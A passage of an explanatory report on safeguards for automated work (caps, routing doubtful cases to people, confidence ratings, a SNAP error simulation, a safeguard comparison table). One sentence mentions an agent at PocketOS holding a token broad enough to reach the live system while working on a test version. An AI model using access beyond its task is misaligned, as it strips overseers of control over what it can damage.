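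According to the other regulator, the FCA, the company's controls stopped $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was meant to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. Two teams that should have spotted the problem missed it. The trader noticed after about 15 minutes and cancelled, by which time the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, or less than 1% of what it had received. The cancel option worked mainly because the algorithm sold slowly, which in effect was a cap on its speed.

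A hard cap on the total value would have stopped the whole order, and the company's New York desk already had one. This desk instead had a hard cap of $2 billion on each stock, which the company later cut to $250 million. The two regulators fined the company about £62 million in total, almost certainly far more than the missing cap would have cost.

A deployer can also limit what a system can do. Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secret data to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. PocketOS's agent, by contrast, held an access token with permissions so broad that it could reach the live system while working on a test version.

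### Send people only the doubtful cases

The wholesaler's clerk has an hour to check 400 reminders, of which 20 are wrong. Suppose the program marked the 60 it was least sure about, and these included 15 of the 20 errors. If the clerk checked only those, each would get a minute instead of nine seconds, and a quarter of them would be wrong instead of a twentieth. A clerk who caught 60% of the 15 errors would stop nine, or 45% of the total. A bored clerk who checked all 400 reminders and caught 14% of the errors would stop about three. Routing would therefore raise s without changing v, but the five errors the program was confident about would go out unseen.

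Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this idea in an online fact-checking experiment (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI model GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

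In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability. They were more accurate than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and less accurate outside that range. At 50%, where the AI did no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time. In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged statements under five arrangements. The table also includes the AI's accuracy when it decides everything.

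| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People who see one of three AI probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise people alone | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

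Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about achieved nearly all the available gain. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Agarwal and colleagues attribute people's weaker results on the cases where the AI was confident mainly to overconfidence in information they had found themselves, not to distrust of the AI.

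They also estimated the results for a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, assuming that people respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Alone, the model gets 86.4% of the statements right. The best policy still sends 13.9% of them to people, but this raises accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Each extra correct answer therefore takes about 35 human decisions, or 25 minutes of work. A newspaper might pay for that work to avoid a serious error, but the wholesaler wouldn't pay for it to avoid a slightly embarrassing email.

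Every mistake in this experiment counted equally. If some mistakes are far more serious than others, the deployer should also send people the cases where a mistake would be most serious, even when the machine's confidence is high.

Routing also needs a machine that can flag its likely errors. *The Checking Problem* tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial firms, and measured how much of the output people would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%. They would have to review all of it if the tool gave no confidence ratings. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and rate its confidence for each item cut the share to 49%. The study set the confidence cut-offs on half the cases and tested them on the other half, where the 1% limit held in 17 of 20 set-ups.

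Having the tool reread its output cut the share a little further, to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version. The limit then held in 16 of 20 set-ups, and accuracy didn't improve. For summaries of long documents, the tools' stated confidence was almost useless, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the test documents were tidier than real ones. A deployer would need to repeat the test on its own work before letting half of it through unread.

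### Food benefits, a simulation

Targeted checks and ordinary checks can make up for each other's weaknesses. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, any state whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay at least 5% of the benefits itself. At that error rate or above, a state that issues $2 billion a year would owe at least $100 million.

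*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used official records of past errors to simulate three ways for experienced staff to check cases before payment. In the first, a statistical model ranks households by risk, and staff search the riskiest cases. In the second, an AI system reads every file and flags particular discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the third, which combines the two, staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest households, and then search cases without flags.

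The AI system is hypothetical, so the results depend on assumptions about how well it would work:

- Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there.
- The AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the file, and 80% of its flags are right.
- Checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.
- The AI can't find what the file doesn't reveal, such as a job the applicant never mentioned.
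- Labour costs $40 an hour, of which the federal government pays a quarter.

Of the 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that started at 6% or more in the data, the combined method brought 26 below the threshold, searching by risk alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Searching by risk typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method. In California, flags alone met the target quickly. In Massachusetts, the AI ran out of errors it could detect, and staff had to search for the rest.

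Much of the cost advantage follows from the assumptions. A flag leads to a correction 64% of the time, so each corrected error takes about 8 minutes. Even if every part of every case contained an error, ordinary searching would take 20 minutes per correction. The combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, including how often the AI detects errors and how long checks take. But the cost estimates exclude building the AI system and connecting it to state computers, and the simulation doesn't measure whether the extra checks would delay payments to families. A state would need to test the method on real files before relying on the sevenfold figure, but the penalty the state could face is large enough to justify a trial.

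### Keeping the work manual

The wholesaler can also have a clerk handle the reminders without the program, which costs $10 a reminder instead of 67 cents. Customers then get the clerk's errors instead of the program's. In the fact-checking experiment, people working alone made 60 more mistakes per 1,000 statements than the best routing policy and spent more than twice as long. But manual work keeps the clerk in practice, and a clerk is unlikely to make the same mistake 400 times in a morning.

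Not doing the task at all also has a downside. If the charity rejects machine translation, for example, the immigrants get no translations.

If 2% of invoices are large enough that a wrong reminder could lose the wholesaler an important customer, the clerk could write those reminders by hand and leave the rest to the program. This would add about 19 cents per reminder on average, less than the 50 cents per reminder the wholesaler pays for the clerk to glance at all of them.

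### Matching the safeguard to the error

Which safeguard to buy depends on how often errors occur, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether they are independent or have a common cause, such as a misread date column.

| Safeguard | Frequent or rare errors | Reversible or irreversible harm | Independent or shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second automatic check | Both, if false cancels are few | Both, if it runs before the action | Independent; shared only if it uses different information |
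| Undo | Both | Reversible only | Both, if someone notices in time |
| Delay | Frequent errors that later information corrects | Both | Both, if the later information is reliable |
| Staged release | Rare | Both, though the first batch still does harm | Shared |
| Cap | Rare and very costly | Both, but most valuable for irreversible harm | Shared, if it limits the total |
| Routing doubtful cases to people | Frequent | Both, if the action waits for the person | Independent errors that the machine is unsure about |
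| Manual work | Errors that the machine makes more often than people | Irreversible harm that no cap can limit | Shared |
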